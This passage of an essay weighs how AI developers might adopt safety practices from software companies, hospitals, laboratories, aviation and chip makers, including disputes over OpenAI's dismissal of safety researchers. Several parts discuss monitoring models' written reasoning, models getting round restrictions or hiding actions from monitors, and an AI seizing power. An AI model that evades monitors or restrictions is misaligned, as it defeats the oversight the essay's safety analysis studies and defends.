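Engineers working on these products also had to take security training every year. A game for very young children was exempt.

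If reviewers found a pattern of faults during the Final Security Review, the team had to go back and repair the earlier step that should have caught them, perhaps the training or a scanner. Microsoft kept the central security group small so that product teams stayed responsible for their own security. Lipner and Howard considered such a group critical, and thought the first security drives would have been much harder without active support from senior management.

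#### Whether it worked

In 2005 Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to claim firmly that Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) had improved security, but their early figures were good. In two years Microsoft had issued one security bulletin for the new version of its web server, about a component that was off by default. Microsoft later reported that Windows Vista was on course for about half as many vulnerabilities as the version of XP before it, despite having more code. The researcher Dan Kaminsky tested Office with malformed files and found almost a hundred bugs in the 2003 edition and seven in the 2010 edition.

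Most of these numbers come from Microsoft and compare one product with its predecessor. Counts of reported flaws also depend on how hard outsiders look. Kaminsky's result is more convincing because he looked for faults himself, although programming tools in general improved over those seven years. The SDL probably made the software safer, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

In 2023 Chinese government hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and stole 60,000 emails from ten State Department accounts. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) reports that the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government body, found the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The board quoted Gates's memo at length and found that the company had "drifted away from this ethos", according to CRN's *Microsoft’s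 ‘Inadequate’ Security Behind Cloud Email Breach*. Much of the board's criticism concerned operational and strategic decisions, which the SDL, as a process for writing software, doesn't cover. The SDL was compulsory and had existed for 19 years, but it had evidently not been enough to keep security ahead of competing priorities.

### Google's volunteers

A unit test is a short program that checks whether one small piece of code works as intended. In 2005 most Google engineers wrote few of them. They said their code was too hard to test or that they had no time, and many saw no reason to change because the company was doing so well.

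At one point, more than 80 per cent of updates to Google's home page contained bugs that affected users, and engineers had to withdraw them, so the team's technical lead ruled that every change must come with tests. Bender recounts in *Testing Overview* that the number of emergency updates halved within a year, although the team was making more changes than ever. This first success therefore came from an order by someone who controlled one important program. Engineers elsewhere who wanted a feature on the home page had to comply, and many found it frustrating.

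A group of volunteers called the Testing Grouplet used the example to persuade everyone else. They had little money and no authority, and they worked in the fifth of their time that Google let engineers spend on their own projects. Mike Bland, who took part in the campaign, describes it in *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture* (2014).

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The volunteers begin with talks, guest speakers and free books |
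| April 2006 | They post the first one-page testing lesson in the company's toilets |
| August 2006 and March 2007 | Company-wide events to repair broken tests and write missing ones |
| Late 2006 to early 2009 | A full-time team, the Test Mercenaries, joins other teams for about three months at a time |
| January 2008 | Another event introduces much faster tools |
| March 2010 | A central system starts testing every code change in the company within minutes |

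The volunteers also taught new recruits, who had fewer habits to unlearn. Their Test Certified scheme divided the work into levels that a team could adopt as quarterly goals. At the first level, a team only had to set up the tools and measure how bad its testing was. At the second, it had to set its own rule requiring tests for new code. A dashboard showed every team's level, and teams began to compete. By 2015 the scheme had helped more than 1,500 projects.

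#### When the volunteers needed managers

The volunteers considered asking senior leaders to make testing compulsory but decided against it. Bender explains that a mandate on how to write code would have gone against Google's culture and probably slowed things down. Bland says such orders "will almost certainly backfire".

The volunteers still needed managers for anything that cost money. About a year and a half into the campaign, Google was paying for full-time Test Mercenaries, and consultants from ThoughtWorks worked on the mission for a year and a half, according to *Testability and cost of change* (2012). The engineering productivity department backed Test Certified. Most importantly, only official teams could replace the old central testing service, which could not cope with the demand that persuasion had created. Volunteers working one day a week could not have supplied the computers.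 Nearly every team reached the third level soon after the new system arrived in 2010.

Google made tests compulsory only at the end of the process. Reviewers may now block a code change that has none, and few people object because nearly everyone writes tests anyway.

Bland and Bender credit the change to themselves or their colleagues, and there is no similar company without volunteers to compare with. Bland admits that the Mercenaries' results varied and were hard to measure. Google was also hiring quickly, so some of the change may have come from new staff rather than from existing staff who were persuaded.

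A bigger difficulty for AI developers is that a release review mostly helps strangers and takes up the team's time, whereas a unit test mostly helps the person who writes it. She finds her mistake within seconds, and her colleagues can change her code without fear of breaking it. Volunteers at an AI developer might persuade teams to adopt a monitor that also spots failed experiments, or a log that makes results easier to reproduce. They would find it much harder to spread the habit of pausing runs. And if major models come out every 110 days or so, a campaign as long as Google's would span about sixteen of them. Google could wait for the last reluctant team because that team's bugs mostly hurt its own product, but a single unmonitored training run can harm people outside the company.

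### Staff who brought ethics into product teams

Three studies from before the current generation of AI agents describe technology workers who tried to introduce fairness and ethics reviews. Their experience was closer to that of AI safety staff.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). Work on fairness had depended on individuals who cared about it and pursued it without much process. The participants thought a checklist could give these people some backing, but only if it fitted the way teams already worked. They also feared it would reduce a difficult judgement to ticking boxes.

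Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Most described companies that reacted to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and measured performance in ways that gave responsible AI work little credit. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed workers whose job was to bring ethics into products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and could not express their results in the numbers that managers rewarded. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising problems was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

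Google's testing volunteers had also worked under pressure from launches and metrics. But they could count broken tests and emergency updates, and testing soon made other people's work easier. The ethics staff had neither advantage, so goodwill among colleagues helped them less.

These studies rely on what people chose to tell interviewers, so they can't show how common the problems were. They also concern unfair products more than catastrophic ones. Today's AI developers have given safety staff more formal standing than most of these workers had, with advisory groups and a named officer. But personal risk is still a problem, and so is reorganisation, as the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows.

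### What staff at AI developers can do

An employee who thinks a model is unsafe can object through the company's own channels, but an objection alone doesn't delay a release.

Some employees can also stop work, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts. But leaders have to grant this authority first, so staff can't use it to start the change. It also covers only events that set off an alarm, such as a model breaking into another computer. An engineer can't use it to stop a plan to build next year's models in a way that makes them harder to monitor, though such a plan may matter more.

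Staff have most influence when many of them threaten to leave. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, 95 per cent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned. But several of the people best known for worrying about safety apparently did not sign, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Staff who act together push for whatever most of them want, which may be a faster company or a successful share sale.

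People who want more caution are usually in a minority, and if they resign, they can no longer object from inside the organisation. Transformer counted eight people known for such concerns who left OpenAI in the months up to May 2024. Jan Leike complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, gave up his shares so that he could criticise the company. The public learned a good deal from those who left, but OpenAI closed Leike's team and moved its work elsewhere. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports Kokotajlo's later estimate that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI remained. If this critic's estimate is roughly right, the resignations left fewer people to object the next time.

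The effect may also reach beyond one company. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly because he did not want to join a race to build AI that improves itself. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry should slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* mentions both events but does not show that the first caused the second. The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents after it had given all three executives other reasons to call for a slowdown.

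#### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or alignment, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The background was a dispute about whether people will be able to follow how future models reason. Current models write out their steps as they work, and monitors can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. The three had argued inside OpenAI for keeping this monitoring possible, and had raised concerns about new designs that might make models more capable but harder to understand. In September an article described such a design in OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a leak and began looking for the source, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over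 Signal Chats*.

Security staff asked three OpenAI researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with an outside safety researcher on the app Signal. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. This account is from the Wall Street Journal's reporting, which appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

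OpenAI says its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note from OpenAI's research leaders, in which the company says the breach went beyond what the researchers have described. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, says it forgives mistakes made in good faith, and prefers to keep the details of individual cases private. It has since spoken of a "pattern of misconduct".

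The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, which says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, but has also said he half hopes it was only a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people.

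The public evidence does not show who is right. A company has good reason to protect its model designs, and disappearing messages make a leak harder to investigate, but people who handle secrets also use them as an ordinary precaution. OpenAI has not said what information it believes the three mishandled, so nobody outside can check its account, and the three have an obvious interest in defending their own account.

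The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports Wang's fear that employees will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. She has a grievance, but OpenAI could test her prediction by letting an outside body survey its staff anonymously and compare the answers with any earlier ones it has.

A clear rule about what staff may share would help. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, it told those employees to share information freely except in certain categories, such as model architecture, so its engineers know in advance what they may discuss. But the researchers at OpenAI were worried about architecture, and under Anthropic's rule they could not have discussed it with METR either. A developer could close that gap by naming one or two outsiders, bound to secrecy, with whom staff may discuss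 concerns about a secret design. It could also promise that someone independent of management will examine any dismissal of safety staff.

### Whether only outside pressure works

Some observers doubt that either leaders or staff would build serious safety processes without pressure from customers, journalists, courts or governments. Microsoft acted after computer worms embarrassed it and angered its customers. Most of the practitioners whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed said their organisations also responded to outside pressure. OpenAI set deadlines for disclosing incidents only after outside researchers found its agents' posts on a German wiki.

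Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, wants journalists, experts and campaigners to hold AI companies to account. He thinks such work has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. This is partly because many people at these companies want to do the right thing, and partly because executives fear their staff will conclude that they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. So on his account public criticism works largely through employees, and he counts their objections and resignations as part of the pressure.

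In Wiblin's own example, public criticism won only part of what he wanted. Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal law under which the government could halt the training of a model only by proving to one particular court that the risk was imminent. The draft would also have overridden many state laws on AI safety. Within weeks of the draft becoming public and drawing heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. But Wiblin notes that the company still did not seem willing to let states halt a model, which was the point he cared about most.

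Organisations can change without outside pressure. Google's engineers started writing tests without a scandal forcing them to. Anthropic published its first safety framework before any law required one, though by then its founders had built the company's reputation on safety. The .NET group stopped work to address security before Gates wrote his memo.

Outside pressure also tends to produce changes that outsiders can see. Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they used a checklist, and they reported nearly perfect use, but there was no clear benefit to patients. Microsoft's customers were harder to satisfy with paperwork, because they could see that the software was unsafe when a worm infected their computers. People outside an AI developer rarely get such clear evidence that a model is unsafe until it has done some harm.

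Judging by these cases, companies adopt a process without outside pressure when it soon makes their own work easier, as testing did. When a process mainly protects other people and slows the company down, its supporters inside usually need outside help. Many AI safety processes fit this description, and competition makes them harder for one company to adopt alone. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because rivals might carry on. No chief executive or group of employees can solve that problem for the whole industry, but a law can, and perhaps an agreement among rivals like the White House Accord can too, if they keep to it.

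### How to tell which driver matters

Outsiders can impose the same burden on every competitor and protect employees from their employer, but they can't design a good monitor for a system they have never used. The people who run the system can, and they are also the first to notice when colleagues have found a way round the monitor. Leaders can take thousands of people off other work, pay for computers, and promote someone whose false alarm delayed a launch. In both software companies, staff came up with the methods and managers provided the resources. The companies differed mainly in how early managers stepped in and whether customers were already complaining.

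Two success stories can't show how often each route fails, and companies where a memo changed nothing, or where the volunteers gave up after a year, seldom publish histories. A better test would use the dated records developers already hold. For each safety process, an auditor could find out when it was first proposed, first funded and made compulsory, and which incidents or laws came shortly before each step.

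The auditor could start with OpenAI's rule on monitoring training runs, which followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. If the auditor found that engineers had proposed such monitoring a year earlier and managers had refused to pay for it, the company had the idea but lacked the pressure to act on it. If managers had offered the money and research teams had resisted the delay, a firm order might have been enough. If nobody had proposed monitoring, neither leaders nor staff had seen the need for it, so being more persuasive would not have helped either group.

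## Do methods from established industries suit fast-moving research?

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which use "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" to keep one person's mistake from leading to disaster (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). But reactors and airliners change slowly, and the people who run them have had decades to learn how they fail. An AI developer replaces its main product several times a year and often doesn't know what the new one can do.

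Reporting trouble, stopping work and checking one another's results should work better in AI research than some other borrowed methods, because people can do them without understanding a model very well. Calculating how often a model will fail, or proving that it will behave correctly, would require people to understand it much better than they do now.

### What the routines depend on

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Hospitals | AI research |
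|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | Mostly, such as loss of cooling | Mostly, such as fires and worn parts | Many, such as infections and wrong doses | Some, but new models bring new ones |
| Repeated tasks | Yes, with written procedures | Yes, on every flight | Often, though patients differ | Launching runs and answering alerts, but not deciding on releases |
| Frequent feedback | On small faults | On small faults, from flight recorders | On many kinds of harm | On runs and alerts, but not on catastrophes |
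| Stable staff | Operators train for a particular plant | Crews change but train to a common standard | Many staff move between jobs | People change employers and teams often |
| Agreed measures of harm | Radiation doses, unplanned shutdowns | Crashes, aircraft passing too close | Deaths and infections, with some disputes | Few |
| Outside inspection | Regulators, some based at the plant | Regulators and separate accident investigators | Periodic inspections | Limited, and often by agreement with the developer |

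The largest difference between established industries and AI research is that the hazards in established industries are known. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by an engineer from oil refining and chemicals, describes reliability engineering as a combination of statistics, maintenance planning and the study of failures and near misses. One of its main tools is probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how often each part fails and use those estimates to work out how often the whole system will fail.

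Suppose a tank needs at least one of two pumps running to stay cool. If records from hundreds of similar pumps put each pump's chance of failing on a given day at 1 in 1,000, both should fail on the same day about once in a million days, as long as nothing can disable both at once. An AI developer can make the same calculation for two monitors, but the failure rates come from tests on earlier models. If the next model hides its actions in a way neither monitor can detect, those rates no longer apply.

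Even in aviation, engineers can't rely on testing alone. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) analyse what safety engineering for critical systems such as aircraft flight control offers AI safety frameworks. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that many hours, so engineers also have to argue from their understanding of the design. AI developers have no comparable understanding of how a large model produces its behaviour.

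Stable staff may matter less than expected. On a military aircraft carrier, planes take off or land every 48 to 60 seconds, according to PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a guide from a US government health agency. Much of the crew is about 20 years old and has had only months of training. Newcomers can learn the work because it changes little from year to year. At an AI developer, both the staff and the work change, so an experienced colleague may teach a procedure that no longer fits the current model.

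Catastrophes are rare in every industry in the table, so people have to learn from smaller events, as air traffic controllers do. AI developers have plenty of these, such as blocked commands and false alarms, but they know less than people in those industries about which ones could lead to something worse.

### Nine years, or 31 launches

Arnold had read about Genesis Health System, an Iowa-based group of five hospitals that needed most of a decade to change its culture. It counted "serious safety events", in which care fell short of the expected standard and caused more than minor, temporary harm. The number reportedly fell to zero over about nine years.

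*Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system* (Cropper, Harb and colleagues, 2018) describes a programme with seven parts. Managers went round the wards asking about safety, oversight teams met, and staff held short meetings about current dangers. The health system also trained some employees to coach their colleagues, recognised people who caught a problem in time, taught everyone about risky habits, and set a "red rule", the usual term for a rule nobody may break.

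Robinson's 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, figures that also appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, average one every three and a half months. If an AI developer began a programme like Genesis's today and took nine years to match the hospitals' result, it would make about 31 launches in that time at the same rate.

Genesis took nine years to reach zero, but patients presumably benefited earlier, so this comparison is easy to overstate. Providence St. Joseph Health, another American hospital group, told government reviewers that its serious safety events had fallen by 52 per cent within two years, the time in which a developer would make about seven launches. Launches may also be the wrong unit, because a developer that starts 40 training runs a week will start about 600 between launches. Its staff can therefore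 practise starting and pausing runs far more often than releasing a model.

The larger problem is the weak evidence from Genesis. Four of the paper's five authors worked there, and Genesis staff investigated and classified the events. Deciding whether care fell short of the standard is partly a matter of judgement, so a committee that grew more lenient over the nine years would have recorded an improvement even if care had stayed the same. The paper's summary mentions no comparison hospitals.

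Similar programmes have the same weakness. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' Evidence Synthesis Program reviewed research on them in 2019. Serious safety events had fallen by 55 to 100 per cent after the four most thorough programmes, but no study had compared its hospitals with others over the same period, and the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. The programmes can also be expensive. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 in five years and its budget for the work from $690,000 to $3.3 million.

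*High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) summarises a better, more recent comparison, between the 18 facilities where the VA began its own programme and 121 others. The 18 facilities improved more on teamwork, fair treatment of people who make mistakes, and openness about errors, and their staff reported more events. But there was no significant difference in serious safety events. The VA had chosen the 18 partly because they were already performing well, so they may have had less room to improve, and greater openness may have led staff to report harm they used to leave out. Even so, the results are a warning to any AI developer that plans to judge its safety programme by a staff survey, because attitudes and reporting can improve for at least a year or two without a measurable fall in serious harm.

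A developer also can't learn much from a run of launches without a disaster. If each launch had a 22 per cent chance of causing one, the developer would still get through 12 launches unharmed about one time in 20. By the same reasoning, the risk could still be about 9 per cent per launch after 31 launches without a disaster. That is far too high for a catastrophe, and the risk from future launches could be higher still if the models are becoming more dangerous.

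### When safety rules reach researchers

University laboratories resemble AI developers more than hospitals do, since scientists value their independence and keep changing their methods. Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey, who study how organisations respond to regulation, did extended fieldwork at an American university that was introducing a safety management system into its laboratories. The university had agreed to build the system to settle a case with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Under the system, it assigned duties, trained people, inspected laboratories and tracked whether anyone had fixed the faults.

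*Governing the Gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) describes how practice never matched the rules exactly, because general rules could not anticipate everything that happens in a working laboratory. The people who kept the gap small were mostly safety managers and coordinators in the middle of the organisation. Some did only what their job descriptions required. The more effective ones accepted that the gap would never close completely but continued to work on it by discussing where practice fell short, asking questions beyond their own jobs, piecing together different people's accounts, and finding practical compromises that kept the work close to what the rules required. Huising and Silbey call this "relational regulation".

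Suppose a laboratory keeps failing inspections because its waste bottles have no labels. An inspector can record the same violation every month. A coordinator of the kind Huising and Silbey admired would ask the students why, learn that the labels are locked in an office after six o'clock, and put a roll beside the sink. She would also tell the central safety office, in case other laboratories had the same problem.

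A later paper by Huising, *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), explains why scientists at one university tended to cooperate more with radiation safety specialists than with biological safety specialists. Both groups had formal authority, but the radiation specialists still did menial jobs in the laboratories themselves, so they knew the people and the work. The biological safety specialists had passed such jobs to others.

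An AI developer could apply this fairly directly. A safety engineer might spend a day a week with each research team, fixing broken logs and clearing false alarms. She would learn which rules people work around, and the researchers would have a reason to welcome her. Since she might become reluctant to report researchers she has befriended, someone else should do the formal audit.

Huising and Silbey's work fits the sociotechnical view best, because people made the rules workable by adjusting both the rules and the work. It is also evidence that a formal system can be useful before researchers believe in it, provided the organisation pays people to keep making it fit. But the fieldwork examined how people complied and did not measure how many accidents the system prevented. The hazards were also mostly familiar, so a coordinator who lets a chemist depart slightly from a rule about solvents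 can tell whether the compromise is safe, while a safety engineer who agrees to a similar compromise over an AI model often can't.

#### High-containment biology

Biology laboratories have long worked under numbered safety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on them. It is harder to establish how well biologists follow the rules, and much of what AI safety writers repeat about this is anecdotal.

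People who had worked with dangerous organisms told Arnold that some rules seemed excessive. One required anyone who got material on their hands to wash them for 15 minutes. Staff suspected that such rules existed to protect the institution from blame. Arnold also heard that laboratory workers generally did as little for safety as they could get away with, and that laboratory heads argued for the lowest safety category they could justify. These are a few people's recollections, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. But AI developers have a similar temptation, since each judges for itself whether its model has reached a level that calls for costly safeguards.

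The evidence about single accidents is firmer. In June 2014, staff at a high-containment laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prepared anthrax samples with a method that might not have killed all the bacteria, then sent them to colleagues in less protected laboratories. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though nobody fell ill. In its own investigation, the CDC concluded that the main factor was the lack of a written study plan reviewed by senior scientists. Like the virus researchers who put off changing their filters, the staff were trained and knew the danger. Such investigations still don't show how often staff skip a step and nothing happens.

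When people skip steps without consequence, the shortcut can become the new standard, as it did for Hopkins's drilling crews. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, called this the normalisation of deviance. Burdensome rules that don't suit the work encourage this, and an AI developer would create many of them if it required a nuclear plant's paperwork for every minor experiment.

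### What software companies found about review and speed

Some evidence supports researchers who fear that safety review will slow them down. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that Google now owns, has spent years surveying people who build and run software. Its founders, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported the early results in *Accelerate* (2018), which draws on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations.

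The researchers asked teams whether a manager or committee outside the team had to approve changes to software already in use. Teams that needed this approval released changes less often, took longer to make each one, and were slower to restore service after a failure. Their changes failed as often as other teams' changes. The researchers concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process.

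DORA studied the question again in its 2019 report, which had about 1,000 respondents. Organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be "low performers". The report again found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

The 2.6 figure partly reflects how DORA defines low performers. Releasing software slowly counts towards that classification, and waiting for a committee takes time. The finding about failures is more informative, because if committees prevented many failures, organisations that use them should have had fewer.

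The surveys also can't establish cause and effect. A company that has had several bad failures may create a committee in response, which would make committees look worse than they are. Respondents chose to take part and estimated their own failure rates. They may also mean different things by "outside approval", since one committee might examine the code while another only signs a list.

DORA's researchers favour review by a colleague on the same team, plus automated tests that reject changes that break something. Both checks happen while the author still remembers the work. The researchers would have a central committee coordinate between teams and improve the process rather than review each change, because outsiders who see hundreds of changes can't understand each one. People also need to know what approval involves. In DORA's 2019 report, respondents with a clear process for approving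 changes were 1.8 times as likely to be in the best-performing group.

#### Why ordinary failures may mislead

In these surveys, a failed change usually means something like a slow website or a broken payment page, which the team can repair or reverse. Review might not reduce such failures but still be worth having to guard against rare disasters.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year and 500 of them need a $2,000 repair, for a total of $1 million. A committee prevents none of these failures, but once in ten years it stops a change that would have cost $100 million. This saves an average of $10 million a year, ten times the cost of the ordinary repairs. The committee would still look useless in DORA's figures, because even in the year it stopped that change, the number of failures would fall only from 501 to 500, which no survey could detect.

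This example shows that we can't use DORA's measure to determine whether committees stop disasters. An AI developer can reasonably use DORA's methods for changes that it can quickly undo, such as a new display for test results. It needs a reviewer outside the team for changes that could do permanent harm, such as giving a model in training access to the internet or switching off a monitor. If the reviewer receives only a few of these changes a month, she will have time to understand them.

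### Teams whose job is to find faults

High-reliability organisations mostly repeat an operation they already know. An engineer who replied to Arnold thought AI developers should instead study companies that keep designing new things and whose mistakes have serious consequences, such as makers of computer chips and driverless cars.

A company can't easily correct a chip after manufacturing it. In 1994, after its Pentium processor turned out to make occasional errors in division, Intel set aside $475 million, largely to replace the chips. Chip companies therefore often have a separate verification team, sometimes larger than the design team. By the engineer's account, these testers compete to find as many important faults as they can, with limited computing power and a schedule of a few years. They are less inclined to treat testing as a formality than testers at organisations with settled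 routines, because finding a fault counts as success.

The testers keep a verification plan that lists what they have to check, and they update it as they learn more. They also maintain a safety case. Before release, senior people, including the chief executive, examine the evidence and decide whether to go ahead, wait, or release a more limited version.

Driverless-car companies add a way to limit the damage from what they don't yet know. A company may start in one district, in daylight and good weather. Before its cars drive in rain or darkness, it extends the plan and the safety case to those conditions and tests the cars, mostly in simulation. An AI developer could similarly let a new agent read files for a month before letting it change them, and give it network access later still. This is iterative deployment with evidence required before each step, much as Brundage wanted.

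Large testing teams don't guarantee a working product. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only about one chip project in seven got a working design the first time it was manufactured. Chip designers also have an exact description of what the chip should do, so testers can tell for certain when an answer is wrong. A driverless car is closer to an AI model in this respect, because nobody can list every situation it might meet on the road. But a company can confine a car to certain streets, whereas a general-purpose model may receive any request a user can type.

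The incentive to find faults seems easier to borrow from established industries. At most AI developers, people gain prestige by making models more capable. A company could also promote testers for finding faults that delay a release. It should reward them according to how important the faults are, because a team that gets credit for every fault will soon find many minor ones.

### A machine that has to work the first time

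Achiam was saying years before Robinson resigned that AI should adopt safety practices from other engineering fields. In 2022 he imagined hundreds of pages of specifications, describing how a system should behave in each use and how much error to tolerate. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who researches AI safety, answers him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He doesn't consider himself an expert on such engineering, but he watched how they did it:

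1. They establish exactly what the device must do in every situation that matters.
2. They find out what conditions it will meet, such as heat, vibration or an enemy trying to disrupt it.
3. They understand it well enough to predict its overall performance from the properties of its parts.
4. They run tests that produce many measurements and compare these with the predictions. A mismatch can reveal a problem that nobody had thought of.
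5. They check every stage of construction, then test the complete device as realistically as they can.

These methods need competent people who care about the result even when nobody is watching, and an organisation that studies its near misses. The sensor sent into the sun's atmosphere worked on its first trip, although nobody could test it there beforehand.

Byrnes argues that the method fails at the first step for AGI. He imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist. An AI that could invent such a business would be valuable because nobody could specify its work in advance.

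Yet he thinks AGI will need this kind of engineering. Developers can test an AI safely up to a point, but eventually it will have a real opportunity to take power permanently, and it has to behave well the first time that happens. He doesn't know how to get the necessary understanding. He suspects that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives rather than its actions. He also thinks AI companies lack the ability, culture and time to do the work, and mostly lack even the desire.

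Byrnes argues that specifying only what the AI must never do is not enough, because a clever system that follows only the wording of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes in it. If the system reliably follows the intention behind them, he says, the single instruction "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. One reader of his essay suggested a more practical way to specify prohibitions, based on Leveson's work. To keep a device from being struck by lightning, engineers can treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a condition they must prevent, without describing everything else the device does.

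That seems right for conditions that people can check from outside the model. An engineer can verify that a training run has no route to the internet, or that a model cannot change its own monitor. She can't verify in the same way that the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, and Byrnes's objection still holds for that condition.

Another reader wanted developers to make AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks and build from there. Byrnes compared this to perfecting a car on a warm, dry indoor track. A car that works 99.99 per cent of the time there may still fail in cold rain, so it can be reliable without being robust. OpenAI found a similar gap between tests and real use with its long-running model.

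Redundant monitors might help, as backup pumps do. If three monitors each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if the monitors are copies of the same model, they may all miss the same one in ten. A developer could build monitors in different ways and count how often they fail together, which would be more useful than knowing how often each one fails.

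A reader with experience of large cloud systems wrote that each improvement in reliability beyond 99.9 per cent takes far more money than the last, and also means giving up more features and making changes more slowly. An AI service that performs a million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day at 99.9 per cent reliability and ten times a day at 99.999 per cent. A company racing its competitors will be tempted to stop at 99.9 per cent.

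Defenders of iterative deployment would reply that developers who take small steps don't need to get everything right the first time. Byrnes answers that if people feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, testing a bomb a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size, would not make the full-sized one safe. The analogy holds only if the small tests give no warning. OpenAI's incidents did give some warning, since its models got round restrictions long before they could do catastrophic damage. Nobody yet knows whether the most dangerous behaviour will also appear first in a milder form, and a developer that relies on gradual steps is assuming that it will.

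### Which methods to borrow

| Method | How far it carries over | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting mistakes and near misses without blame | Almost unchanged | Reports arrive sooner, and the same fault recurs less often |
| Authority to stop work | Almost unchanged for training runs | Staff pause a run when someone plants a serious alert |
| Safety staff who work inside research teams | Well, with separate auditors | Fewer workarounds in the records of actual runs |
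| A separate testing team | Well, but it also has to look for behaviour that nobody specified | It finds serious faults that the designers missed, and releases change as a result |
| Checklists | For known steps, with a revision for each new model | Teams notice when someone has deliberately left out a step |
| Calculating failure rates | For ordinary equipment such as shutdown systems | The predicted rate matches the results of drills |
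| Proving that the whole system is safe | Only for conditions people can check from outside | Predictions about a new model's behaviour prove accurate |

The first two depend on how people treat one another, and aviation's experience with that is somewhat encouraging. After crashes in which junior crew members saw the problem but didn't press the captain, airlines began training crews to challenge one another and captains to listen. An AI developer can copy that training without knowing what its next model will do. It can also copy the practice of keeping more people on duty than a quiet shift needs, in case an emergency takes up one person's whole attention.

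The last row calls for research as well as reorganisation, but a developer can start measuring its progress now. Before each launch, the testing team could write down how often it expects the new model to get round a restriction in situations the tests didn't cover. After two months of monitored use, someone outside the team would compare the forecast with what happened. If the team predicted 5 cases in 10,000 tasks and the monitors found 60, the company would learn that its tests don't yet predict real use, and it should keep the next model's access narrow. At one launch every three and a half months, it would have about ten comparisons within three years.

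## What failed in incidents at AI developers: the tools or the organisation?

Until developers have collected comparisons like these, incidents are the most direct evidence about their safety processes. Enough is public about four incidents at OpenAI between 2024 and 2026 to ask which tool was missing, what the rules didn't cover, and which habit allowed the problem.

### A week to test GPT-4o

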